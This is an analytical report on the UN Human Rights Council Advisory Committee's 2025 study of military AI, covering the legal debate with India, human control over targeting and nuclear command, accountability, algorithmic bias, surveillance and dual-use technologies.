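# The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's study of military AI: findings and recommendations

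## The study's mandate, scope and legal basis

The United Nations Human Rights Council is a body of 47 member states that meets in Geneva to promote and protect human rights. It relies for research on its Advisory Committee, 18 independent experts whose committee the Council set up in 2007. In July 2025 the Committee published *Human rights implications of new and emerging technologies in the military domain* (UN document A/HRC/60/63). The UN issued the study in Arabic as *آثار التكنولوجيات الجديدة والناشئة في المجال العسكري على حقوق الإنسان*. Artificial intelligence features in most of the study. Armed forces already use AI to analyse intelligence, plan logistics and inform battlefield decisions, and some weapons can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention.

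The Committee applies international human rights law and international humanitarian law together. Human rights law consists of the treaties and customary rules that bind states to respect and protect individual rights. Humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a war may fight and sets out whom they must protect. India denies that human rights law governs military AI at all, and if India is right, much of the study lacks a legal basis.

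The Committee's studies do not bind states. Its founding resolution gives it no power to adopt resolutions or decisions, so its recommendations have only as much effect as governments and the Council choose to give them. Many of the treaties the Committee cites do bind the states that joined them, so the dispute over which law applies matters more than the status of the study.

### How the Committee came to write it

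Six states (Austria, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Panama, Peru and Uruguay), none of them Council members at the time, submitted the request in September 2022. The Council adopted it as resolution 51/22 on 7 October 2022 without a vote, which does not require unanimous support. According to the Geneva Centre's record of the session, *Human Rights Council* (2022), Russia distanced itself from the text and France announced that it would abstain. The United Kingdom and the United States joined the consensus.

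The sponsors' draft, the UN Human Rights Council's *Human rights implications of new and emerging technologies in the military domain* (2022), asked the Committee to take account of "ongoing discussions about the applicable legal framework", which became ongoing discussions "within the UN system" in the adopted version. The draft wording could be read as an admission that the applicable law was still unsettled. The adopted wording avoids that implication and refers the Committee to the UN's other forums, where states had been discussing autonomous weapons for years. UN Geneva's press summary from the day of adoption, *Human Rights Council Adopts Six Resolutions, Appoints Special Rapporteur* (2022), still uses the draft phrase and so slightly misstates the mandate.

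The work took almost three years. The Committee formed a drafting group led by Buhm-Suk Baek of South Korea, with Javier Palummo of Uruguay as rapporteur, the member who presents the text. It also invited outside experts, including Erica Harper, head of research at the Geneva Academy. She spoke about the risks of transferring military technologies to other settings, according to the Academy's *Our Expert Inputs UN Discussion on the Regulation of Emerging Military Technologies* (2023). A public questionnaire drew 22 replies, including one from the campaign group Privacy International. Its *PI submission on human rights implications of new and emerging technologies* stressed how blurred the line between military and civilian technology has become.

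A draft dated 13 February 2025 went before the full Committee on 18 February. The *Report of the Advisory Committee on its thirty-third session* (2025) lists 14 members in the drafting group at that point, while the final study lists 11. On 21 February the Committee told the group to finish the text in light of the discussion and circulate it to all members for approval. The final version is dated 14 July 2025.

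The Advisory Committee relied on debates inside the UN, the 22 replies and secondary research, and built its analysis around scenarios that new technologies might produce (paragraph 5). It mentions no fieldwork, such as visits, tests of systems or interviews with people harmed by them. The resolution had no budget implications, and few armed forces would have let outsiders examine their targeting software anyway. The lack of fieldwork hardly affects the legal argument, which anyone can check against the treaties, but it matters a good deal for claims about harm. When the Committee writes that a technology may violate a right, it has usually identified a way the violation could happen, without establishing that it has happened or estimating how often.

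### What counts as military technology

The Advisory Committee defines its subject broadly. The "military domain" covers the operational environment of armed forces and defence-related activities, and expressly includes security forces (paragraph 6). "New and emerging technologies" are those still under development or recently brought into service, often with the potential to transform how forces operate. They draw on AI, neuroscience, biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics, and range from weapons and computer hardware to software (paragraphs 6 and 10). Nearly all are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. The Committee concedes that its categories are hard to define precisely and calls its framework flexible.

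The study covers autonomous weapons, brain–computer interfaces for soldiers, facial recognition at borders, AI in nuclear command systems and lasers. Because its scope is so broad, several of these subjects get only a few paragraphs. India complained as early as 2022 that the scope was too broad.

The Committee's definition of the "military domain" includes security forces, so it also covers policing and border control in peacetime. There is no serious dispute that human rights law governs these activities. A state that wants to keep human rights law out of the subject must therefore either reject the definition or limit its objection to armed conflict.

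### Two bodies of law at once

The Advisory Committee starts from the position that international law, both treaty and customary, already applies to the development and use of these technologies, and that states must also ensure that non-state actors within their jurisdiction comply (paragraph 11). It adds that human rights law applies in both peace and armed conflict (paragraph 12).

Some rights survive even a war intact. In a public emergency, states may suspend certain obligations under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty in this field, a step that lawyers call derogation. The Committee lists rights that they may never suspend:

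- the right to life
- the prohibition of ill-treatment
- the prohibition of slavery and servitude
- the principles of legality and non-retroactivity, which prevent a state from punishing people for acts that were not crimes when they committed them
- freedom of thought, conscience and religion

Privacy and freedom of expression, which the Committee invokes repeatedly elsewhere in the study, are not among the rights that states may never suspend. In a declared emergency, a state can restrict both further, but only as far as the emergency strictly requires. Human rights law therefore gives firmer grounds for objecting to lethal AI systems than to surveillance systems.

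States cannot suspend the right to life, but the Covenant prohibits only *arbitrary* deprivation of life, not all killing. In wartime, whether a killing is arbitrary depends largely on humanitarian law, and above all on three rules that the Committee identifies as the main difficulty for autonomous weapons (paragraph 26). Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Precaution requires the parties to take feasible steps to verify targets and limit civilian harm.

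Software might identify a man as a member of an armed group while he is asleep at home with his family. In an armed conflict, the other side may attack him even as he sleeps, if he really is a fighter. The commander must first take feasible steps to confirm who he is, must weigh the likely deaths of his family against the advantage of killing him, and should consider whether another time or weapon would spare them. The man has the same right to life in a peacetime police operation, but officers may use force against him only when they cannot avoid it, and must arrest him if they can. The test of proportionality also differs, because police must judge force against the threat he poses, whereas the commander's test concerns the harm to everyone around him.

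Humanitarian law also applies before a weapon is used. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to the Protocol that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The Advisory Committee notes that this duty of legal weapons review formally binds only parties to the Protocol, though some other states also carry out reviews (paragraph 14). The United States, which is not a party, conducts such reviews. India is not a party either. Each state reviews its own weapons, and Article 36 creates no outside body to check the result or confirm that a review took place.

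The state must check the weapon against the Protocol and any other rule of international law that applies to the state. That wording leaves room for human rights law, and the Committee wants reviewers of AI-based autonomous weapons to consider the rights to life, privacy and non-discrimination (paragraph 32). The dispute with India is partly about whether reviewers have to do so.

### India's objection

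On 25 September 2025, when the Committee presented the study to the Council, India thanked the experts and then disputed the basis of their work. The argument in the Permanent Mission of India, Geneva's *Statement by India under Agenda Item 5* (2025) comes to this:

1. Humanitarian law, and not human rights law, governs the use of these technologies in the military domain.
2. Humanitarian law balances humanitarian needs against military necessity, so forums that specialise in it are better placed to deal with the subject.
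3. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons, provides such a forum, and a group of government experts already discusses lethal autonomous weapons there.
4. So questions of scope and of human control belong in the CCW.

India first objected to the Council as a forum and later added the legal premise to support that objection. In the Permanent Mission of India, Geneva's *General Comments by India on Consideration of the Resolution* (2022), its delegate said only that the Council was the wrong forum, that the topic lay outside its mandate and that it should not duplicate the CCW's work. The Permanent Mission of India, Geneva's *Statement by India at the 31st session of the Human Rights Council* (2024) claims that humanitarian law "and not the law of human rights" is "applicable to the military domain". By 2025, India had replaced "applicable"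 with "governs".

The 2024 wording is wrong as a general statement of law. The International Court of Justice addressed almost the same argument in its 1996 advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons. Some states had argued that the Covenant was meant for peacetime and that only the law of armed conflict covered unlawful killing in hostilities. The Court answered that the Covenant's protection does not cease in war, except where a state validly derogates, and that no state can derogate from the right to life. It added that the law of armed conflict, as the more specialised law, determines which killings in hostilities are arbitrary.

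That addition partly supports India's position. If "governs" means that humanitarian law supplies the test for a lawful attack in war, the Court agrees. The Advisory Committee agrees in substance, writing that humanitarian law mainly governs force in armed conflict (paragraph 42). It would have helped if the Committee had said so where it sets out the law. In paragraph 12 it states that the right to life continues to apply, but omits the qualification, and in paragraph 14 it cites the 1996 opinion for a different point, that humanitarian law covers weapons not yet invented. The sponsors' draft resolution described the two bodies of law as "complementary and mutually reinforcing", which is reasonable but does not tell a commander what to do when they conflict.

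The fullest account of what human rights law adds to humanitarian law is in General Comment 36, which the Human Rights Committee adopted in 2018. That committee, which is separate from the Council and the Advisory Committee, is made up of the experts who monitor the Covenant. General Comment 36 accepts that lethal force consistent with humanitarian law is generally not arbitrary. But it also says that unlawful attacks on civilians violate the right to life as well as the laws of war, and that states must investigate suspected violations and consider the effect on the right to life when they develop or acquire weapons. India and the United States are both parties to the Covenant. On this reading, they must examine new weapons even though Article 36 of Additional Protocol I does not require them to, so India's premise has a practical consequence.

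General comments and the Court's advisory opinions are not binding. But in 2004 the Court repeated its view that human rights law continues to apply in armed conflict, and in 2005 it applied that view in a binding judgment between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. This leaves very little support for the claim that human rights law does not apply at all in the military domain.

India has a better case on the choice of forum than its legal premise suggests, because that choice is separate from the question of which law applies. The CCW might still be the right place to negotiate even if human rights law applies in full, since states send weapons experts there and can agree on binding protocols, which a study for the Council cannot produce. But the Council would not have to stay silent even if humanitarian law were the only law that applied, and in practice it does act on violations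 of that law. In the same week that it commissioned this study, it extended UN work to preserve evidence of serious violations of humanitarian law in Sri Lanka, according to the Geneva Centre. India could reply that preserving evidence of past crimes is different from setting rules for future weapons.

The complaint about duplication applies to only part of the study. The CCW experts discuss lethal autonomous weapons, but not border surveillance or brain implants. The amended convention also excludes riots and other internal disturbances, so it does not cover much of what security forces do with these technologies. Even on autonomous weapons, the Advisory Committee finds human rights largely absent from the experts' discussions (paragraph 28). It asks states to bring human rights law into the CCW (paragraph 84), the forum India prefers, rather than move the talks to the Council.

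## Targeting, human control and responsibility for unlawful harm

Autonomous weapons, the subject of the CCW talks, are only a small part of military AI. Armed forces also use software that helps people decide whom to watch, detain or attack. The Advisory Committee distinguishes AI decision-support systems, which analyse data to inform a human decision, from autonomous weapon systems, which can attack without waiting for one (paragraphs 19 and 25). Even a decision-support system that uses advanced AI may have no autonomy, and a weapon does not need AI to be autonomous. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes humanitarian law, counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because the victim sets them off. It does so in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper that does not cover decision-support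 systems.

Diplomats, too, mostly left out decision-support systems. Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026), in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, report that until recently multilateral talks on military AI dealt largely with lethal autonomous weapons. A UN exchange in June 2026 was meant to widen the discussion, but the United States and Israel, both prominent military users of AI, took no active part. Treating decision support more leniently than autonomous weapons makes sense if human approval is a strong safeguard, but sometimes it is very weak.

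### Seconds to approve a target

A usable test of human control is how many of the machine's errors the operator catches. Suppose, using invented figures, that an army's software scores the men in a city by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. It passes the highest scorers to an operator who has 20 seconds for each, or 180 decisions an hour. If one in ten of those men is a civilian and the operator approves every name, 18 civilians an hour go onto the strike list, the same 18 who would have been added without an operator.

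An operator with 20 seconds to check a target will probably catch very few mistakes. To verify the target, he has to look at something besides the software's conclusion, such as drone footage or an informant's report, and he barely has time to check that the name matches the photograph. He also can't easily inspect the software's reasoning. Many AI systems are "black boxes" (paragraph 23), so he may not know whether a man scored highly for carrying a rocket launcher or for sharing a phone with his cousin. Human Rights Watch warns in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) that this ignorance can stop operators from scrutinising recommended targets and correcting errors before anyone fires.

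An operator may also stop checking a machine's recommendations carefully because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output even when training, intuition or other intelligence points the other way. The Advisory Committee describes this bias in connection with nuclear weapons (paragraph 52) and lists it among the dangers of deploying military AI generally (paragraph 71). An operator who has approved a hundred names as targets without hearing of a mistake has little reason to examine the next one closely, especially if he must justify rejections but not approvals.

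However, deferring to a machine is sometimes right. The Committee accepts that these technologies can improve speed and accuracy (paragraph 77). If the software makes fewer mistakes than human analysts, an operator who repeatedly overrules it on a hunch will get more civilians killed. But to judge whether to defer, the operator would need to know the software's error rate in that city and against that enemy. The ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, partly because opponents try to deceive them. Those opponents have the same reason to deceive targeting software.

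Humanitarian law requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions. A commander who chose the pace of targeting has a weak defence in claiming that 20 seconds was all the checking that was feasible. The ICRC argues that an autonomous weapon's speed cannot excuse a failure to protect civilians if the attacker could feasibly have used a slower method that let a person intervene. By the same reasoning, an army that generates more targets than its staff can check should generate fewer.

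Having only seconds to decide is a much better excuse when an enemy attack forces the quick decision. A sailor who sees a missile approaching the ship has little time, but also has far less to find out, because there is no need to check whether the target is a civilian. The time available is therefore a bad measure of control unless we also consider what the person has to establish in that time.

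Even when approval is hurried, a person sees each name before the strike and can refuse it, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon will probably not know which person or object will trigger an attack. This difference helps investigators and is a good reason to keep the Committee's two categories, but it does not show that systems requiring human approval are under better control.

### Nuclear command

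The Advisory Committee distinguishes between using AI to detect threats and using it to decide on a nuclear strike (paragraph 50). States now seem to use AI in nuclear systems mainly for early warning, intelligence and decision support. The Committee mentions one system reportedly built to operate after a crippling attack, but notes that it predates modern AI. The description fits the Soviet system Perimeter. The Committee offers no evidence that any government lets AI launch a nuclear weapon.

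A government can keep that rule and still lose much of its control. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* describes leaders with little time to act receiving a list of countermoves devised by algorithms. If AI also produced the warning, software has supplied both the evidence of an attack and the possible responses, and the leader is left to choose from the list or reject it.

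The Committee explains how the warning itself could be wrong (paragraphs 51 and 52). A system might mistake harmless activity for an attack, or hackers might feed it false signals or corrupt its training data. Deep-learning systems, which learn patterns from large amounts of data, are hard to question because their reasoning is opaque, and fast automated processing can leave people too little time to question them. Human doubt proved valuable in September 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning of five American missiles to be false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more.

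In August 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France committed to keeping human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* adds that there are no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to enforce the principle. Scientific advisers to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit group, feared that a "human in the loop" might be necessary but insufficient, because AI and other technologies can undermine the information that human relies on. Their concern prompted the study NTI (2025).

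This failure differs from the operator's because a president is not reviewing 180 names an hour and can consult advisers. But the president and advisers may all be relying on the same bad data, in which case more deliberation will help only if someone has an independent source.

### What counts as human control

The Advisory Committee considers the extent of real human control one of the main concerns about military technology (paragraph 9). It finds general agreement that people must keep control of autonomous weapons, but no specific international rule to ensure this (paragraph 28). The agreement depends on vague terms. The CCW's expert group called human judgement "essential" in 2019, and a group of 70 states called in 2022 for "appropriate control, judgment and involvement", but the experts still disagree about what makes control "meaningful". The Committee also leaves open whether, and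 how far, international law requires human oversight of targeting, detention and the use of weapons (paragraph 22).

In November 2026, the CCW's member states still could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). That same week, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control.

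From the various proposals, the Advisory Committee collects limits on targets and on the operating environment, compulsory human supervision and mechanisms for accountability. It sets no thresholds for any of them. The ICRC's 2025 paper is more useful on this point, because it derives its limits from existing humanitarian law:

1. People, and not machines, must judge whether an attack is lawful.
2. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and strikes without further human action.
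3. The user must therefore judge, at the moment of activation, every strike that the weapon might carry out.
4. Nobody can do this unless strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

The ICRC would allow attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as warships or radars, and only where no civilians are present. It would cap how long the weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how many attacks it makes. A person should be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. If that is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

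When a ship's gun fires at incoming missiles over open water for ten minutes, the captain can foresee nearly everything it might hit. But someone who uses a drone to search a city for armed men for six hours cannot know who will walk past, or whether a man with a rifle will have surrendered by the time the drone finds him. The ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a weapon and a soldier about to shoulder one may look alike to a sensor. This is partly why it wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

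Human Rights Watch proposes similar limits and adds that operators must understand how a system works. It would apply these rules to policing as well as war, so its proposal fits the Advisory Committee's broad subject better than the ICRC's paper does.

Armies want autonomy most where supervision is hardest, for example when the enemy has jammed their radio links. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, considers whether people could instead authorise a system's actions beforehand, through a kind of contract covering future situations that unfold too fast or too slowly for ordinary supervision. Advance authorisation is partly compatible with the ICRC's position, since the ICRC also places the legal judgement at activation. The main disagreement is over how much may change between the authorisation and the strike. Little is likely to change in ten minutes at sea, but someone who authorises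 the drone over the city six hours before it strikes can know almost nothing about the person it will attack.

### Dignity and the Martens clause

The arguments for human control so far depend on machines making mistakes, but the argument from dignity holds that even a perfectly accurate autonomous weapon would wrong the people it killed. The Advisory Committee warns that algorithmic classification and targeting can reduce human life to data and push aside the moral considerations involved in human judgement (paragraph 8). It cites Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, who raised the issue of autonomous weapons at the Human Rights Council in 2013. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes and that it treats its victim as a set of data points.

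A great deal of killing in war is already impersonal. An artillery crew firing at a position 20 kilometres away does not consider the value of each life there, and humanitarian law permits the attack. Someone who wants to ban autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity but keep artillery has to explain the difference. The best explanation is that a person chose the artillery's target, while the autonomous weapon matched a human being to a profile. The men on the operator's list were also matched to a profile, so if that is the indignity, a 20-second human approval hardly removes it, and the objection also applies to much of decision support.

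The Committee invokes dignity and the right to life together, but the two could conflict. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers would, a ban would protect dignity but lead to more civilian deaths. Current evidence does not show that such a weapon exists, least of all for attacks on people in cities.

Supporters of a ban also appeal to the Martens clause, which provides that where treaties are silent, people remain under the protection of principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The Advisory Committee places the clause in the Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes (paragraph 27), but it comes from another treaty of the 1899 Hague peace conference, Hague Convention (II) on land warfare. This error does not affect the argument. A more important problem is that the Committee overstates the clause by presenting it as a requirement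 that weapons comply with humanity and public conscience.

The Committee records two replies: even supporters of a ban often treat the Martens clause as a basis for regulation rather than prohibition, and some opponents doubt its legal value. That doubt goes too far, because the International Court of Justice, in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, called the clause an effective means of addressing rapid changes in military technology. But the Court did not derive a complete ban on nuclear weapons from the clause, and it would be surprising if the clause prohibited autonomous weapons more clearly than nuclear ones.

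Public conscience is also hard to measure. Human Rights Watch counts at least 129 countries in favour of negotiating a treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons. That is good evidence of what governments want the law to become, but it fits poorly with a claim that the law already bans these weapons. The clause works better as a reason to negotiate. The ICRC's 2025 legal analysis leaves out both the clause and the ethical arguments, and still concludes that strict limits apply.

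### Convicting a person

Suppose an operator approves a strike that kills a man who turns out to be a baker. Individuals could then be held criminally responsible, or the state could be held legally responsible. The Advisory Committee fears that opaque AI-assisted targeting will make both kinds of responsibility hard to establish (paragraphs 23 and 29).

A prosecutor usually has to prove what the accused knew or intended. The operator trusted the software, and an honest mistake about a target is generally not a war crime. His commander may have known that the list contained errors without knowing which names were wrong. The developers worked years earlier and never saw the victim's name. Knowledge or intent is even harder to prove with an autonomous weapon, because nobody chose the individual victim. Human Rights Watch concludes that operators would often escape criminal liability for unpredictable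 machines and that civil claims against developers would also face obstacles, leaving an "accountability gap".

The gap in criminal responsibility is real but easy to exaggerate. Many civilian deaths in war already lead to no conviction, often because no crime took place. A commander who sends a weapon known to be unpredictable into a crowded street has made a blameworthy choice before the weapon selects anyone. Whether that choice is criminal depends partly on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, and international courts have disagreed about that. The ICRC insists that the decision to launch an attack always belongs to a human, who remains answerable for it. That identifies who has the duty, but a prosecutor would still need evidence.

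### Holding the state responsible

The Advisory Committee says that discussion of state responsibility is only beginning (paragraph 29). It asks whether a state can be responsible for the conduct of a weapon whose actions humans cannot predict, given that the existing rules assume human conduct (paragraph 31).

The Committee makes attribution look harder than it is. A state is already responsible for everything its armed forces do, including what they do with their equipment. A soldier who activates an autonomous weapon acts for the state just as clearly as one who fires a missile. The CCW experts agreed that states bear responsibility for wrongful acts involving these weapons, and under a draft by their chair, whatever members of a state's forces do with them is attributable to that state (paragraph 30).

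Besides attribution, the law requires that the act breach an obligation, and the machine's unpredictability complicates this second requirement. If an army tested a weapon thoroughly, used it with care and still killed the baker through an unforeseeable fault, it may have broken neither the rule of distinction nor the rule of precaution. The strike would then be attributable to the state but not unlawful. The Committee comes close to this point in observing that duties to take preventive measures may not be enough to establish responsibility for unforeseeable acts (paragraph 31).

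States could close this gap by agreeing to pay for the harm whether or not anyone was at fault. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whose work the Committee cites, has proposed a related system of "war torts", which would make states liable for serious violations even if no individual is convicted. The gap is already narrower in peacetime policing, because its stricter rules would make it hard for a state to justify a killing that none of its officers had judged necessary.

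### What explainable AI can repair

Research on explainable AI tries to show why a system produced a given result. The Advisory Committee is fairly optimistic about it, and says that it has already made AI more transparent and easier to adopt in high-risk settings (paragraph 77). The Committee cites two publications from 2020 in support. Both are older than many of the general-purpose models that, according to Joris and colleagues, increasingly underpin military AI, so they provide little evidence of how well anyone can explain those models.

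If the system had explained that the baker's score rested on a phone number once used by a fighter, a careful operator might have asked who was using the number now. Investigators could also use a stored explanation to work out whether the fault lay in the data, the design or the approval. That would make it easier to assign blame and would serve the human rights principle that people should have access to information about these technologies and their effects (paragraph 78).

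The Committee warns that greater transparency can also violate privacy and expose weaknesses in a system (paragraph 77). An enemy who learns which signals the software uses to identify fighters can avoid them, or plant them on someone else. The Committee does not discuss other limits of explanations. An explanation shows why the software flagged the baker, but not whether he was a fighter. It also takes time to read, and an operator with 20 seconds may simply find a plausible reason reassuring.

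The ICRC makes the strongest demand on this subject. It holds that using a weapon whose output a person cannot understand, predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing", and that weapons based on machine learning are likely to be of this kind. Such weapons differ from the soldiers and artillery that commanders already rely on. An army can question a soldier and put him on trial, even though it cannot inspect his brain. It can also measure how artillery shells scatter on a test range and expect much the same in battle. A learning system may behave differently once its surroundings change, so good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in a city where no one has tested it.

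## Bias, surveillance and dual-use technologies

A learning system may also make far more mistakes about some people than about others. The Advisory Committee identifies several ways such bias can enter a military system. Developers often train on huge data sets that reproduce old prejudices (paragraph 69) or leave some groups out (paragraph 79). They also build their own values and assumptions into the design (paragraph 67). Testers can then miss the problem if they test the system on too narrow a range of people (paragraph 72).

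### A crutch mistaken for a rifle

The Committee gives the example of an AI system that mistakes a disabled person's assistive device for a weapon (paragraph 21). It cites a report to the UN Human Rights Council by the Special Rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities, an independent expert. The report questioned whether an autonomous weapon could judge if such a device made its user a threat. Neither text mentions a real incident, but one could easily happen. For example, developers might train a camera system to spot rifles using pictures of soldiers and pedestrians, hardly any of whom use crutches. They might set it to flag any long, thin object a person is holding, and test it on volunteers from an army base. The system could then mistake a crutch for a rifle, without anyone intending harm, because it has never had to distinguish the two.

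In this invented calculation, 10,000 unarmed people walk past the camera:

| | People | False alarms | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an assistive device | 9,900 | 99 | 1% |
| With an assistive device | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 119 | 1.2% |

The developers could truthfully report that the system clears 98.8% of unarmed people, even though it is 20 times as likely to flag someone with an assistive device as someone without one. Leaving the 100 device users out of the test would have raised the figure only to 99%, so the disparity barely affects the average. Even testers looking for the disparity could miss it in a small test. If only five of the volunteers used assistive devices, there would be about a one-in-three chance that the system flagged none of them.

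War makes this worse because injuries leave more people using assistive devices. If these people make up 5% of those passing the camera instead of 1%, they account for more than half of the false alarms, even with the same software.

A false alarm at a checkpoint may lead to a search, but an autonomous weapon could kill the person before anyone checks. Even if software never mistook a crutch for a gun, it would not be safe to fire on everyone with a gun, because civilians carry guns in many places and humanitarian law requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

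The Committee wants developers to build fairness into their algorithms and recruit diverse teams, and wants testers to consider factors such as age, race and gender (paragraphs 69 and 72). The list is only illustrative, but it omits disability. If software mistakes crutches for rifles because its training data include too few people on crutches, adding more pictures of them would help. The Special Rapporteur thinks that a data set representing the full diversity of disability would be hard to build but not impossible. But at 400 metres a camera may not capture enough detail to distinguish a crutch from a rifle, however good the training data. The army could then set the system to flag only the clearer cases, but it would miss more real rifles, which would put its own soldiers at greater risk. Without separate error rates for each group, a commander might not know that he was making this trade-off,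 although the rates alone would not show him how to make it.

The example also supports a stronger legal argument than the Committee makes. The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires its parties to protect disabled people in situations of risk, expressly including armed conflict. India is a party, so it can hardly maintain that human rights law has no place in the military domain, at least where disabled people are concerned.

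### Surveillance at borders and in policing

Border guards and police increasingly use AI for surveillance, prediction and biometric identification (recognising people by physical features such as faces or fingerprints). Promoters of these tools promise quicker emergency responses, smoother border crossings and less crime (paragraph 39).

The Committee mentions biometric checks at entry points and biometric identification during arrest or detention (paragraph 40). Identifying an unknown person is usually more error-prone than confirming a traveller's identity, because the software compares the face with everyone on a list instead of with one passport photograph. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the software wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. If police search a list of 10,000 names, they will get a false match for roughly one innocent person in ten.

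These errors affect some groups more than others. Facial recognition is prone to misidentify Indigenous people and people of African descent, especially women, so the Committee warns that it can violate the right to non-discrimination. The Special Rapporteur adds that it is also prone to misidentify people whose faces differ because of conditions such as Down's syndrome, and people who unexpectedly turn away from the camera. Software that claims to recognise emotions may misread autistic people or people who have had a stroke, which could be dangerous if checkpoint guards use it to look for threats.

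Predictive tools can discriminate without analysing faces. The Committee traces much biased profiling to how authorities collected data in the past. If police searched one neighbourhood more than others, their records will show more offences there. Software trained on those records will recommend more patrols there, and the extra officers will record still more offences.

Better accuracy would reduce some of these harms but worsen others. Drones and facial recognition let the authorities follow individuals through public places from a distance. The Committee sees this as a threat to freedom of movement, association and assembly, as well as to privacy and non-discrimination (paragraph 41). More accurate recognition puts protesters at greater risk because it makes them easier to identify. If developers correct the software's poor performance on a persecuted minority, they also make that minority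 easier to track. Governments and companies can also violate privacy by sharing biometric data without consent, however accurate the matches are.

States may restrict privacy, movement and assembly for a legitimate purpose, so the Committee's list of rights is not enough to determine which systems are unlawful. A gate that checks a passport and deletes the image is much easier to justify than a drone that records everyone at a demonstration. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026) calls on states to show that each military AI system is lawful, necessary, proportionate and subject to independent oversight, and rejects "national security" as a blanket excuse. This test is sensible, but outsiders can apply it only if the state admits that the system exists.

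### Autonomous weapons in police hands

The Committee sees growing interest in autonomous weapons for border control and domestic policing (paragraph 42), though it names no force that has used one. If police used such weapons, the stricter peacetime rules on force would apply, and membership of an armed group would no longer be enough to justify killing a target.

The Committee takes its general test for police use of force from the UN's Code of Conduct for Law Enforcement Officials. The UN's 1990 principles on police use of firearms set a stricter standard for lethal force. Officers may intentionally kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life, and they must normally give a warning first.

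A sensor-controlled gun might detect a man climbing a border fence at night. If the two countries are at war and he is an enemy soldier, the army may generally attack him unless he is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. In peacetime he may be a smuggler or a refugee, and climbing a fence threatens nobody's life, so shooting him would be unlawful even if the gun identified him perfectly. Shooting him would be lawful only if he were about to kill or gravely endanger someone and no warning or lesser force could stop him in time. Even an accurate profile of the man cannot establish either condition.

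Supporters of police robots could reply that a robot does not have to shoot to protect itself, even where a frightened officer would. This is a good reason to send a remotely operated robot into a siege, but it does not require letting the robot decide whether to kill.

The law is harder to apply in occupied territory, because soldiers may fight and police in the same streets. A weapon set up for combat could be unlawful if used for crowd control later the same day.

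### Dual use in both directions

Dual-use technologies can pass from civilian companies to armies, and from armies to police. Clearview AI, an American company, built its facial recognition service from millions of images taken from the internet. Many national regulators ruled that this broke data protection law. According to Privacy International's *statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the company still offers its technology, reportedly to militaries as well. Ukraine's defence ministry began using it in 2022, and Ukrainian officials have used it to identify dead soldiers. This can spare families years of uncertainty, but the people in the database did not agree to their images being used to build a military tool.

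Privacy International sees this case as part of a wider change in which armed forces draw on data of every kind, not only traditional intelligence data. Governments and occupying powers also apply AI to biometric data in routine identity checks, at border crossings and in surveillance of public places. Once soldiers do this work, the distinction between military and police technology makes little difference to the people under surveillance.

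Technology also moves from military to civilian use. Drones were common military equipment before police and border guards adopted them, and interest in autonomous weapons for policing could lead to a similar transfer. In a 2023 report to the UN Human Rights Council, the UN's expert on human rights in counter-terrorism warned of discrimination built into new security technologies and a lack of meaningful legal oversight.

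The European Union's AI Act limits the use of AI on biometric data, but Privacy International points out that these limits do not cover military or defence purposes. Because the exemption depends on purpose, an army can use software without following the Act's limits, while police in the EU must follow them when using the same software. Human rights law protects privacy in both settings, but it contains no comparable list of prohibited AI practices.

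Dual-use technology is hard to regulate because the category is so broad, and the Committee acknowledges that its boundaries are unclear. If nearly every new military technology is dual-use, the label does not help a legislator decide what to restrict. A ban on facial recognition software would cover the program that unlocks a phone, while a rule limited to products made for armies would not cover Clearview. It makes more sense to regulate particular uses, such as tracking a crowd or selecting a target, although inspectors can examine a machine much more easily than they can establish what its owner intends to do with it.

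### Biology, the brain and directed energy

The Biological Weapons Convention already regulates dual-use science by purpose. A laboratory may keep a dangerous microbe to develop a vaccine, but not to make a weapon. The Committee rightly concludes that the ban also covers biological weapons developed with AI (paragraph 46). However, the convention has no inspectorate, so it is much less clear how the ban would be enforced.

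AI could help people design organisms with unforeseen traits and give malicious users access to dangerous knowledge (paragraph 47). These users might design a biological weapon that evades detection or resembles a natural outbreak, which would delay the response and perhaps treatment (paragraph 48). The rights at stake include life, health and a healthy environment. The Committee is describing a possible future and cites no attack with an AI-designed weapon. Governments can't reasonably wait for an attack before acting, since the first one might cause an epidemic.

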